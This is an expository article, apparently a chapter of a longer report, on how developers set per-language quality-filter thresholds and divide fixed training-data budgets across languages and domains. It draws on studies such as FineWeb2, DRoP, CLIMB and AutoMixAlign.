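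A more direct test would train copies of one base model on different numbers of Hausa safety examples, from none to several thousand, while keeping the rest of the training the same. Native speakers would write the examples and the test prompts, and the researchers would count refusals, harmful answers and confused answers separately. Repeating the experiment with a base model pretrained on more Hausa text would show how far alignment data alone can close the gap.

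## FineWeb2: setting filter thresholds language by language

If a single cutoff discards too much of one language, a developer can give each language its own. *FineWeb2*, by researchers mostly at the AI company Hugging Face and the Swiss university EPFL, took this approach to turn 96 Common Crawl snapshots into a corpus of 5 billion documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script. Nobody could tune filters by hand for so many languages, so the team set most of the cutoffs automatically.

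### Why English cutoffs fail elsewhere

The team started with the filters for FineWeb, their English corpus. Many of these rules measure simple features of a page, and the normal range of a feature differs between languages:

- **Word length.** One rule removes pages whose words are unusually long or short on average, which often contain code or stray letters. Ordinary German words are longer than English ones, and Chinese words have far fewer characters.
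- **Punctuation.** Another rule removes pages on which too few lines end in punctuation, such as menus. Thai writers usually put a space between sentences instead of a full stop, so normal Thai prose can look like a menu.
- **Stop words.** These are very common words such as "the", and a page without any is probably not ordinary prose. The original English rule requires at least two from a list of eight, which few pages in other languages would contain.

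Even counting words is difficult in Chinese or Thai, which don't put spaces between words. FineWeb2 collected programs that split text into words and, for languages without one, used a related language's program.

Before testing any set of cutoffs, the researchers checked what it would remove in nine languages. They rejected the set if a single filter would remove more than 75% of the data in any of these languages, or if it would remove nothing. FineWeb's English cutoffs failed this check for two of the three groups of filters.

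### Cutoffs for identifying the language

FineWeb2 first sorted pages by language using GlotLID, a classifier that recognizes about 1,880 languages and gives each prediction a confidence between 0 and 1. Some earlier corpora used one confidence cutoff for every language, such as 0.7 in mC4 and 0.5 in CC-100. The table shows roughly what a cutoff of 0.7 would remove with GlotLID, and the cutoffs FineWeb2 used instead.

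| Language | Removed at a cutoff of about 0.7 | Cutoff in FineWeb2 | Cutoffs that gave the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3% | 0.88 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Turkish | 5% | 0.88 | 0.87 or higher |
| French | 10% | 0.82 | 0.75–0.93 |
| Chinese | 15% | 0.74 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Hindi | 25% | 0.68 | 0.48–0.56 |
| Telugu | 25% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Swahili | more than 70% | 0.30 | 0.19–0.54 |

To find the last column, the researchers trained models on data filtered at different cutoffs and compared their benchmark scores. They then looked for a formula that would give similar values without any training, and settled on

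cutoff = median confidence − standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

FineWeb2 reports that the formula gave a cutoff in the best range for seven of the nine languages, all except Chinese and Hindi. In Hindi it removed 20% to 25% of the pages, although the best models came from removing 5% to 10%. But the evidence for these ranges is weak. The Hindi scores were 9.8% in the best range and 8.7% to 9.7% elsewhere, and they rose and fell as the cutoff increased.

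Half of the pages labelled Swahili had a confidence of 0.19 or less, so the cutoff was set at the formula's lower limit of 0.3, which removed 64% of the pages. The model trained on the rest scored 10.9%, compared with 8.8% for the model trained without a cutoff, so much of the removed text was probably of little use for learning Swahili.

### How a confidence cutoff can widen gaps

Keeping only confident predictions usually makes the remaining labels more accurate on average. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed that the groups with the lowest accuracy may not share in this improvement. The paper tested classifiers on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the confidence cutoff became stricter, but groups with high accuracy benefited more.

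In one task, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When it answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In another task, identifying hair colour in photos, accuracy in the worst group fell.

Accuracy on a group falls if a classifier assigns higher confidence to its mistakes than to its correct answers. Jones and colleagues did not study language identification, but the same could happen there if, for example, a classifier often mislabels Moroccan Arabic as Standard Arabic with high confidence.

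| True variety | Pages | Correctly labelled | Kept after the cutoff | Correctly labelled among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 900 | 855 (95%) | 815 | 800 (98%) |
| Moroccan Arabic | 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 905 (90.5%) | 865 | 820 (94.8%) |

The cutoff raises average accuracy by more than four points, but it discards 30 of the 50 pages that the classifier had correctly labelled as Moroccan. A lower cutoff for the Moroccan label would save some of those pages, but recovering the Moroccan pages that the classifier had confidently labelled as Standard Arabic would require a better classifier. When Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to be about equally accurate in every group, stricter cutoffs improved accuracy in all groups, but this training requires data with group labels.

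### From a reference corpus to a cutoff

The FineWeb2 team sorted the pages by language, removed near-duplicates, and then filtered the rest. For each language, they measured how a feature is distributed in a reference corpus and derived the filter's cutoff from that distribution. They compared several ways of deriving the cutoffs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average word length of pages follows a bell curve in both English and another language. English pages have a mean of 5 characters and a standard deviation of 1, and the English filter removes pages above 7. Pages in the other language have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the English cutoff would remove half of them.

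| Method | What stays the same as in English | New cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| MeanStd | Distance from the mean, in standard deviations (2) | 7 + 2 × 1.5 = 10.0 |
| Quantile | Share of pages removed (2.3%) | 10.0 |
| MedianRatio | Ratio of the cutoff to the median (7 ÷ 5) | 7 × 7 ÷ 5 = 9.8 |
| 10Tail | Nothing: it always removes 10% of the reference corpus | 7 + 1.28 × 1.5 = 8.9 |

MeanStd and Quantile give the same cutoff here only because both distributions have the same shape. If 5% of the pages in the second language were above 10, MeanStd would remove all of them, while Quantile would raise the cutoff to remove only 2.3% of all pages in that language.

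The choice of reference corpus matters as much as the method. FineWeb2 tried both Wikipedia and Common Crawl pages. A cutoff that removes 10% of Wikipedia articles can remove far more of the web. The team chose 10Tail with Wikipedia for one group of filters, which removed 40% of web text on average, partly because the group contains several filters. A language whose web pages differ more from its Wikipedia will lose more text, so language-specific cutoffs do not guarantee equal retention rates.

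FineWeb2 also keeps some global thresholds. A page in any language must have between 50 and 100,000 words. Turkish often expresses in one word what English expresses in several, so the 50-word minimum requires more content from a Turkish page than from an English one.

### The test with 207 models

To choose between the methods, the team trained 207 models, 23 in each of nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. Each model had 1.46 billion parameters and was trained on 29 billion tokens in one language. The team ranked the models within each language by benchmark score and averaged the ranks, where 1 is best.

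| Filters | Best method and reference corpus | Average rank | Runner-up | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb quality (such as punctuation at line ends) | 10Tail, Wikipedia | 3.00 | 3.56 (Quantile, Wikipedia) | 7.00 |
| Gopher quality (such as word length) | Quantile, Wikipedia | 3.22 | 3.89 (MedianRatio, Common Crawl) | 6.33 |
| Gopher repetition (such as duplicate lines) | MeanStd, Common Crawl | 2.22 | 3.33 (10Tail, Common Crawl) | 6.22 |

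The test provides good evidence that filtering helps, but much weaker evidence about which method is best. With nine languages, chance alone would typically separate two equally good methods by almost a full rank, which is more than the winner's lead in the first two groups. The English cutoffs were usable only for the repetition filters, where their average rank of 4.22 was better than that of no filter but clearly worse than MeanStd's.

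The team used the winning method for each group of filters. In longer training runs, the filters raised average scores in all six languages with detailed results, from 0.9 points in Thai to 3.9 in French. *FineWeb2* reports that its data produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. But in some languages, a corpus that specialists designed for that language did even better.

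### What should be equal across languages?

Separate cutoffs can treat languages equally in at least three senses. A developer could keep the same share of text in every language, such as the top-scoring 30%. The developer could also rescale the scores, for example as standard deviations from each language's mean, and apply one cutoff to all languages. Or the cutoffs could mark the same true quality, as judged by speakers of each language. Quantile and 10Tail set cutoffs using percentiles of a reference corpus, and MeanStd rescales the scores.

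Setting the threshold at the same percentile in each language works well if the pools are equally good and the scorer simply gives lower scores in one language, but it works badly if the pools differ in quality. This is true even when the pools are the same size and a perfect scorer ranks all the good pages above the poor ones.

| Language | Good pages in the pool | Pages kept (top 30%) | Good pages kept | Good pages discarded |
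|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| B | 100 | 300 | 100 | 0 |

Two thirds of the pages kept in language B are poor, and half of the good pages in language A are discarded. Cutoffs based on speakers' judgments would keep 600 pages in A and 100 in B, all of them good. Rescaling has the same weakness as equal percentiles because subtracting each language's mean removes real quality differences along with any scorer bias.

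These differences in quality can affect the resulting model. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) used translated text to control the quality of English and French data separately. When both languages had high-quality text, a bilingual model's English results were within 1% of those of a model trained only on high-quality English. When only one language did, the bilingual model's English results were about 2% worse on average.

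Equal percentiles also don't settle how much data each language should get.

### Evidence on percentiles

Percentiles are popular because raw scores are hard to compare. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called JQL in *Judging Quality Across Languages*. They had 15 people rate 511 English web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, then machine-translated the pages into 35 European languages. They used the ratings to find the language models that judged the pages best, and trained small, fast scorers to imitate three of those models.

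The three scorers ranked pages similarly, with correlations above 0.87, but the one trained on Gemma's ratings gave higher scores than the ones trained on Mistral's and Llama's. A rule like "keep everything that scores at least 3" would therefore keep different amounts of text depending on the scorer. Ali and colleagues instead kept a page if it scored above a certain percentile on all three scorers. They trained 2-billion-parameter models in 13 languages and compared them with models trained on text filtered by FineWeb2's rules.

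| Percentile a page had to exceed | Amount of text kept, compared with FineWeb2's filters | Final benchmark results, compared with FineWeb2's filters |
|---|---|---|
| 60th | 4.8% more | 4.6% better |
| 70th | 15.8% less | 7.2% better |

With a 60th-percentile threshold, JQL kept more text than FineWeb2's simple rules and still produced better models. This shows that JQL's scorers work better than those rules, but it doesn't test percentile thresholds against fixed score thresholds.

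The human ratings in JQL don't guarantee equal quality across languages either. Ali and colleagues checked the scorers in each language with a rank correlation, which would not change if a scorer rated every Basque page half a point too low. The test pages were also translated from English, so they are weak evidence of how the scorers rate pages that Basque speakers write themselves.

*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) provides a more striking example of incomparable scores. A quality classifier trained on four Nordic languages gave about 90% of French pages a score below 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have removed almost all of them. But its ranking of the pages was still useful. A model trained on the highest-scoring French pages averaged 41.5% on benchmarks, compared with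 40.9% when a French classifier chose the pages.

Turki and colleagues also tested how much to keep, using a classifier trained on many languages.

| Language | Average score by share of pages kept |
|---|---|
| French | 10%: 40.6, 15%: 42.1 |
| Spanish | 10%: 38.6, 15%: 39.0 |
| Arabic | 10%: 37.0, 20%: 37.1, 56%: 37.6 |

Retraining the classifier with a different random seed shifted the results by 0.8 points in French and 0.3 in Arabic. The French improvement is larger than that, but the Spanish one could be chance. In Arabic, keeping 10% of the text meant repeating it ten times to have enough for training, and keeping 20% meant repeating it five times. The advantage of keeping 56% may therefore come from less repetition. If so, the best percentile for a language depends on the amount of text as well as its quality.

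In a later study, however, some of the same researchers used one percentile for every language. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) machine-translated about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with existing English classifiers. They then trained a multilingual classifier to predict those scores from the original pages, and kept the top 10% in each language.

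With 1-billion-parameter models, this raised the average benchmark score from 38.5% with FineWeb and FineWeb2 to 41.4%, about the same as the best earlier classifier (41.2%). The classifier gave lower scores overall to languages outside its training data, but it still scored encyclopedia-style text above ordinary web pages. Setting the threshold as a percentile within each language corrects for this shift.

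Borrowing an English standard of quality could also favour English-speaking culture. To check this, Sabolčec and colleagues tested 8-billion-parameter models on questions about different cultures. The model scored 61.6% when the classifier was trained on all the languages and 59.3% when it was trained only on English. It scored 61.4% with the best earlier classifier, so the English standard did no measurable harm as long as the classifier was also trained on other languages.

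### Anomaly detection instead of separate cutoffs

*DCAD-2000* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid setting a cutoff for each feature. It describes every document by eight numbers: length in words, character repetition, word repetition, the shares of special characters, stop words and offensive words, the confidence of the language label, and how predictable the text is to a model trained on Wikipedia. The Isolation Forest algorithm then flags documents with unusual combinations of these numbers.

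The algorithm splits the data again and again at random until each document is alone. Unusual documents take fewer splits. If a document takes *h* splits on average and a typical one takes *c*, its anomaly score is

2^(−h/c)

A typical document scores 0.5, and one that takes half as many splits scores 0.71. The program removes documents that score above the algorithm's default cutoff. This single cutoff on unusualness replaces separate cutoffs for eight features. Across all languages, the method removed about 7.7% of documents, many of which had already passed other filters.

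In eight of nine languages, a model trained on the cleaned data scored higher than one trained on data filtered with fixed thresholds. In Swahili, for example, it scored 0.29, compared with 0.13. In Telugu, the scores were equal. But Shen and colleagues did not compare their method with thresholds derived separately for each language, as FineWeb2's are.

Unusual text can also be good. A page in a minority dialect may have a less certain language label and be harder for a model trained on Wikipedia to predict, and both would make it look like an anomaly. The method could therefore remove a larger share of the dialects that are rarer in the pool.

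### Small languages and hidden dialects

Every method that derives a cutoff from reference text needs enough of that text. With 100 reference pages, a cutoff meant to remove 10% could easily remove anywhere from 4% to 16% of similar pages. With 10,000 pages, the range narrows to between 9.4% and 10.6%.

The reference text can also be in the wrong language. Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers, ended up with an implausible 2 terabytes of web text, most of it in English or German. The stop word filter failed to remove this text because the Dagbani Wikipedia contained so many untranslated English articles that English words had entered the list of Dagbani stop words. After the team cleaned the small Wikipedias and made new lists, the filter removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani text.

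Mislabelled pages are a general problem for rare languages, even with an accurate classifier. Suppose one web page in 100,000 is in a certain language, and the classifier finds 95% of these pages and wrongly adds only one in 10,000 of all other pages. About 9% of the pages with the label would then be in the language. To reduce such errors, FineWeb2 used lists of words that are common in one language and rare in others, and removed pages without any of them. It also kept some pages whose web addresses suggested the right language. Native speakers then checked 2,000 pages for each of three varieties that are closely related to a larger language.

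| Label | Pages really in this variety, before the word lists | After the word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% |
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% |

Even after this extra filter, about 96% of the pages labelled Moroccan Arabic were something else, so a cutoff derived from them would mostly reflect other text. Anomaly detection might even flag the real Moroccan Arabic pages.

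Many dialects have no label. Text in African American English is treated as English and gets the same cutoffs, so setting thresholds for each language doesn't address the gaps between dialects. Setting one for African American English would require a more reliable way to identify it than the tweet-based classifier.

It is also hard to check whether the cutoffs work for small languages. The team examined 197 benchmark tasks in nine languages and found only 84 reliable enough to compare small models. They tested the corpus in five more languages, which leaves more than 1,800 language-script combinations without such a test. In 70% of all combinations, more than half of the documents came from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. For these languages, new sources of text would help more than a better cutoff.

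### Using the method on alignment data

FineWeb2, JQL and DCAD-2000 tested their methods on pretraining text. Ali and colleagues suggest using JQL to select data for instruction tuning and alignment, but only as future work. CONGRAD already applies the simplest version of such filtering to preference pairs by keeping the top half.

Alignment datasets are much smaller than web corpora, so cutoffs derived from them are less precise. CONGRAD had only about 80 pairs per language to choose from. But the small size also makes it easier to base cutoffs on speakers' judgments. A developer could pay speakers of each language to rate a few hundred example answers, including some with low scores, and then set that language's cutoff at the score where, say, 80% of the answers are good enough.

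## Dividing a fixed data budget between groups

Group thresholds determine which items are good enough to keep, but a developer with a fixed budget also has to decide how much of it each group gets. The developer can set *quotas*, which reserve a number or share of items for each group before individual items are chosen. For example, a quota for coding would have prevented AlpaGasus's disproportionate loss of coding examples.

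### DRoP: quotas based on error

One of the clearest experiments on quotas used photos instead of text. Researchers often shrink image datasets to save computing time. Standard methods train a preliminary model on all the images, score each image by how useful it seems for training, and remove the lowest-scoring ones regardless of what they show.

In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) point out that researchers had judged these methods mainly by average accuracy, which can hide very poor results for some classes of image. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images on which the preliminary model's predictions varied most during training. It had arguably the best average accuracy for one type of network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. But when it kept only 10% of the photos, it removed some classes entirely. It also removed more photos from the classes that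 were already hardest for the model.

DRoP works in the opposite direction:

1. A preliminary model trains on the whole dataset, and the program measures its accuracy *r* for each class on separate images.
2. Each class gets a quota based on its error rate. To keep a fraction *d* of the whole dataset, the program keeps this fraction of class *k*:

   d_k = d × (1 − r_k) ÷ Z

Here *Z* is the average error rate, weighted by class size. If a quota is larger than its class, the program keeps the whole class and divides the excess among the other classes in the same way. Within each class, the program picks images at random.

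Suppose three classes have 1,000 images each and error rates of 10%, 30% and 60%. To keep 1,500 images, DRoP would take 150, 450 and 900. For a budget of 2,250, the shares would be 225, 675 and 1,350, but the third class has only 1,000 images. DRoP would take all of them and divide the other 350 between the first two classes, raising their shares to about 312 and 938.

Vysogorets and colleagues tested DRoP on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. It improved accuracy in the worst class over training on all the images, for every combination of dataset and network. When DRoP kept half of CIFAR-100, for example, worst-class accuracy rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by just under 6 points. Most of that fall came from having less data, since removing images at random lowered the average nearly as much. Keeping all the images but giving more weight to errors in difficult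 classes raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points.

DRoP also helped with groups that cut across classes. In the Waterbirds dataset, most landbirds appear against a forest and most waterbirds against water, so models tend to get the exceptions wrong. Quotas for each combination of bird and background improved accuracy in the worst-performing group about as much as more complicated methods that used the full dataset.

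### Why random selection helped

Vysogorets and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. Two equally large classes of numbers follow bell curves, the first with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second with a mean and standard deviation of 1. A classifier assigns every number above a boundary to the second class. The boundary with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the first class and 12.1% of the second. Moving the boundary to about −0.33 makes both error rates 9.1%, which raises the average from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

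A classifier that minimizes average error will choose this fairer boundary if the training data has the right proportions:

(items from class 1) ÷ (items from class 2) = (standard deviation of class 1) ÷ (standard deviation of class 2)

Here the second class needs twice as many items as the first. The relevant spread is hard to measure in real data, so DRoP uses error rates instead. In this example, the error rates give a ratio of about 2.5 to 1, which puts the boundary close to the fairest position.

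The model also shows why the choice of items within a class matters. One existing method removes the items closest to the middle of their class. It happens to remove more from the easier class, but the boundary hardly moves because the method keeps all the items near it. Random removal thins out those items too. Keeping the method's quotas but picking the items at random improved results for the worst class.

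Error-based quotas help only if more data would reduce the error. In the *MPO* experiment, such a quota would have given Swahili more of the safety pairs, but the improvement came from a different training method.

### Two rules for dividing a budget

The general problem is easier to see with a formula. Suppose that after training on *n* different items from group *g*, the model's error rate in that group is

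error_g = c_g × n_g^(−p)

The constant c_g is larger for harder groups, and *p* determines how quickly the error falls. If *p* is 0.5, quadrupling the data halves the error.

A developer might want the lowest average error, with a weight w_g for each group, such as its share of users. At the best division, one more item must reduce the weighted average by the same amount in every group, since otherwise moving an item from one group to another would lower it further. One more item in group *g* reduces the average by about p × w_g × c_g × n_g^(−p−1). Making these amounts equal gives the first rule:

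n_g ∝ (w_g × c_g)^(1/(1+p))

Alternatively, the developer might want the same error in every group. Setting c_g × n_g^(−p) to the same value everywhere gives the second rule:

n_g ∝ c_g^(1/p)

The weights don't appear in the second rule, so the number of people in a group makes no difference.

Suppose the budget is 10,000 items, group A has 95% of the users and group B has 5%, both groups are equally difficult, and *p* is 0.5. The table uses an error rate of 5 ÷ √n.

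| Division | Items for A | Items for B | Error in A | Error in B | Average error per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to users | 9,500 | 500 | 5.1% | 22.4% | 6.0% |
| Lowest average error | about 8,770 | about 1,230 | 5.3% | 14.3% | 5.8% |
| Equal errors | 5,000 | 5,000 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |

Even a developer who cares only about the average can do better than proportional division. Moving 730 items from group A to group B cuts B's error by more than a third and barely affects A's, because A has so much data.

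### Which errors should count?

The choice between the two rules is a value judgement. If each user makes one request, 10,000 requests lead to about 580 errors under the first rule and 707 under the second, equal division. Compared with the first rule, equal division results in about 36 fewer errors for B's users and about 165 more for A's. The case for the first rule is that every error matters equally, whoever experiences it.

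The case for equal errors is that people shouldn't get a worse assistant because few others speak their language. Current user numbers are also a questionable basis for weighting the groups. If an assistant works badly in Yoruba, few Yoruba speakers will use it, and a developer who divides data by usage will then give Yoruba little data, so the assistant will continue to work badly in it.

Safety is another practical reason to aim for equal error rates across languages, because someone with a harmful request can choose which language to use. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, warn that languages with weak protection give people an easy way to misuse a model. For harmful requests, the error rate in the least protected language may matter more than the average.

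But equalizing errors can require giving the harder group far more data. If B were twice as difficult as A, the second rule would give it 8,000 of the 10,000 items, and the error would be 11.2% in both groups. The first rule would increase B's data by less than 60%.

The weights in the first rule are a value judgement too. If both languages get equal weight, regardless of how many people use them, the first rule also gives each group 5,000 items. A developer who judges a model by its average score across languages has chosen equal weights, perhaps without noticing.

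A developer could also set a maximum error for each group and minimize the average within that limit. In the original example, keeping B's error to 10% takes 2,500 items from B. The average error would then be 6.0%, about the same as under proportional division, although B would have five times as much data.

### Temperature sampling and repetition

*Temperature sampling* is a common compromise between proportional and equal division. The developer raises each group's share of the available data to a power between 0 and 1, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. A power of 1 leaves the shares unchanged and a power of 0 makes them equal.

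| Power | Share of a group with 5% of the data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.67 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 29% |
| 0 | 50% |

When the groups are equally difficult and the weights match their shares of the data, the first rule is the same as temperature sampling with a power of 1/(1+p), or 0.67 in the example. For equally difficult groups, DRoP gives a power of 1 − p, or 0.5, because it multiplies each group's size by an error rate that is higher in small groups.

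A power of 0.3 would give B about 2,925 items. If these were all different, B's error would be 9.2%, A's would be 5.9%, and the average would be only slightly higher than under proportional division. But if B has only 500 different items, each would appear about six times. Repeated items teach a model less than new ones. If the repeats taught it nothing, B's error would stay at 22.4% and A's would still rise.

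Scarcity of this kind is common in alignment data. *BYOL* (2026) notes that the Aya Dataset has 204,000 human-written examples in 65 languages, but only 688 in Chichewa, a language of southern Africa. Dividing the total equally would give each language about 3,140 examples, so each Chichewa example would appear four or five times. *BYOL* instead adds examples machine-translated from English into Chichewa. Other developers do repeat scarce data. *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST* (2026) describes a model trained on 21,444 examples used four times each, so that much larger collections would not dilute them.

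### Transfer can change the best division

Both rules assume that data from one group doesn't help the other. Suppose each item from one group helps the other as much as 10% of an item of its own. The first rule would then give B about 390 items instead of 1,230, because B also benefits from A's 9,600. At 14% or more, the rule would give B no data of its own. Equal errors would still require 5,000 items for each group.

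*CREST* (2025) describes a safety classifier meant to work in 100 languages through this kind of transfer. Its developers grouped the languages into clusters and trained the classifier on only 13 of them, one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster. Miao and colleagues found evidence that safety training can transfer in a similar way to languages left out of training, and Neuwinger and colleagues report that such languages gained nearly as much as those in the training data. But they also argue that transfer helps less with harms specific to one culture, because handling them depends on what the model knows about that culture. For example, learning to refuse in English won't teach a model the names of extremist groups in another country.

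### CLIMB: planning language shares

*Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLIMB, a method that estimates transfer between languages and uses it to plan pretraining data. It starts from a language's *effective share*. If Arabic makes up 10% of a mix of 100 billion tokens, but the model predicts Arabic as well as one trained on 15 billion tokens of Arabic alone, Arabic's effective share is 15%.

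The researchers ran more than 300 training experiments and found that this formula fits the results well:

effective share of i = r_i + (sum of α_ji × r_j over the other languages j) × (1 − e^(−η_i × r_i))

Here r_i is the actual share of language *i*, α_ji is the strength of transfer from *j* to *i*, and η_i determines how much of its own data language *i* needs before it benefits fully. Transfer can be negative when one language interferes with another. It matters most for languages with small shares and weakens as the total amount of data grows.

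CLIMB then calculates the ideal balance of effective shares, using a version of the first rule above in which each language has its own *p*. Next, it searches for actual shares that come close to this balance and make the total effective share as large as possible.

To test the plan, the team trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens in 16 languages, changing only how they divided the data. They report that CLIMB scored about 1.85% higher on average than the other divisions. With 7 billion parameters, the gain was 3.4%. The table averages the smaller models' published scores on 14 benchmarks.

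| How the languages share the data | Average score |
|---|---|
| CLIMB | 45.3 |
| Equal shares | 44.0 |
| Planned, but ignoring transfer | 43.4 |
| Shares of the original web text | 43.1 |
| Planned with an earlier formula | 43.1 |

Equal division came second, 1.3 points behind CLIMB, and the two plans that modelled transfer poorly or not at all did worse than equal division. Planning also takes a lot of computation. CLIMB needs six training runs per language, or 96 for 16 languages. Guo and colleagues report that a run uses 64 processors for ten hours on average, so 96 runs take about 61,000 processor-hours.

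A plan with the best average can still do worse than other plans in one language. On a Chinese knowledge test, CLIMB scored 33.7, compared with 34.8 for equal shares. On Chinese questions about what a pronoun refers to, it scored 73.3, compared with 76.8 for the original shares.

The best shares also change with the budget. With little data, CLIMB gives more to simpler languages and those with fewer resources, where the error falls quickly. As the data grows, it shifts towards complex languages, where the error keeps falling. If *p* were 0.4 in one language and 0.2 in another, a tenfold increase in data would reduce the first language's ideal effective share by about a quarter relative to the second's. Copying the shares used for a much smaller model can therefore be a mistake.

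CLIMB's formula can't be applied directly to alignment data. Its predictions are unreliable below about 25 billion tokens, far more than most alignment datasets contain. It also gives any language without data an effective share of zero, although safety training does improve safety in languages left out of its data. The difference probably arises because CLIMB's models are trained from scratch, while a model in alignment training has usually been pretrained on text in those languages.

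### Programming languages

Programming languages pose the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied seven of them in more than 1,000 pretraining experiments and found that, as the data grew, models kept improving in Python but levelled off sooner in Rust.

For each language, they also compared training on 64 billion tokens twice with training on them once and adding 64 billion tokens of another language. For six of the seven languages, adding any other language worked better. The exception was Python, where adding any language except Java was slightly worse than repeating Python. Java improved the most, with a prediction error (loss) of 0.903 when the researchers repeated Java and 0.718 when they added C#, a similar language. In the other five languages that benefited, the error fell by between 1% and 6%. The Java comparisons all use the same model trained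 on repeated Java, so the unusually large gains may partly reflect a poor result from that model.

A developer with few examples in a group might therefore do better to add data from a related group than to repeat the examples they have. The experiment repeated data only once, so it doesn't show how the comparison changes after five or ten repeats.

Finally, the team trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, each on 350 billion tokens of code and 50 billion of ordinary text. One model got 50 billion tokens of each programming language. The other got more Python, balanced amounts of similar languages, and less of the languages that level off early. This planned division gave better average results in writing and translating code, and no language became much worse. But Yang and colleagues tested only one unequal division, so a different one might have done better.

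### Experiments that divide alignment data

Most of this evidence comes from images or pretraining. A few experiments do vary the division of alignment data, though usually between domains.

Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on preference pairs for helpfulness, coding and safety. They compared pooling all the pairs, sampling equally from each domain, and a method that adjusts the division during training:

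1. For each domain, the developer trains a separate specialist model on that domain's pairs alone.
2. While the main model trains, the program measures how much higher its loss is than the specialist's on the same pairs. It counts the difference as zero if the main model is better.
3. The domains where the main model is furthest behind get more weight, or a larger share of the samples.

This resembles the rule for equal errors, but it compares performance in each domain with what a specialist can achieve. A domain that is difficult even for its specialist therefore doesn't take up most of the budget. The table shows average benchmark scores.

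| Preference data | Pooled | Sampled equally | Adjusted weights | Adjusted samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and coding | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.8 | 40.2 |
| Helpfulness and safety | 49.4 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| All three | 51.0 | 45.0 | 54.4 | 53.2 |

Equal sampling was better than pooling for helpfulness and safety, but much worse with all three domains, where it scored 27.7 on one coding test and pooling scored 50.0. Equal sampling repeats small collections more often, so overfitting might be the cause, but the experiment didn't test this. The adjusted versions had the best average every time, but used about twice as much training compute as the standard method.

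Another of their tests shows that the effect of equal division depends on how a developer defines the groups. Corrado and colleagues combined 10,000 safety pairs with ten copies of a small coding set and treated each copy as a separate domain. An equal split then gave safety one eleventh of the samples instead of half. The version that sampled domains equally scored at most 90% on a toxicity test, while the version that adjusted its sampling scored almost 100%. A developer faces the same issue when choosing whether to treat Arabic as one group or as ten dialects.

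The closest experiment on languages used a model that answers questions about images. In *Centurio*, Geigle, Schneider and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of instruction data fixed and varied the share in English. They machine-translated the rest into 99 other languages, in equal shares. The table's second column is an estimate based on the size of their dataset.

| English share | Examples in each other language | Score in languages with the fewest resources | Score in well-resourced languages | Score in English |
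|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 620 | 15.9 | 34.1 | 54.8 |
| 75% | about 1,560 | 18.5 | 34.6 | 54.1 |
| 50% | about 3,110 | 19.3 | 34.4 | 52.6 |
| 25% | about 4,670 | 19.7 | 33.0 | 50.3 |
| 10% | about 5,600 | 18.1 | 32.5 | 50.1 |
| 1% | about 6,160 | 19.1 | 31.7 | 48.9 |

Raising each language from about 620 examples to 1,560 improved the lowest group by 2.6 points and lowered English by 0.7. Further increases added at most 1.2 points, while English continued to fall. In this case, a small quota for every language produced most of the possible gain. Geigle and colleagues also found no benefit from giving languages with fewer resources more than an equal share. Because the examples were translations, no language ran out of data, so the experiment avoided any harm from repeating examples. It also didn't test refusals or preferences.

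Other experiments changed the total amount of data as well as how it was divided. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) added Finnish instructions to an English set in steps, and *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) raised the Thai share from 10% to 30% by adding 4,500 translated examples. Neither design can separate the effect of a larger share from the effect of more data.

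Indirect evidence suggests that the division of safety data matters. Yoon and colleagues trained a model on English safety data only, and it lost 16.4 fewer points of helpfulness in Chinese than in English. In the released Qwen3 32B, the difference was only 1.8 points. They attribute the smaller gap to more intensive alignment in Chinese by Qwen's developers, but the two models also differ in size and in the rest of their training.

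### When items have different prices

A developer's budget is often a sum of money, and examples in a rare language may cost more than examples in English. If an item from group *g* costs k_g, the first rule becomes

n_g ∝ (w_g × c_g ÷ k_g)^(1/(1+p))

Suppose each item costs \$1 in group A and \$4 in group B, and the developer has \$10,000. In the earlier example without transfer, the lowest average error would require about 8,180 items for A and 460 for B, so B would get 18% of the money but only 5% of the items. Equal errors would require 2,000 items for each group, so B would get 80% of the money.

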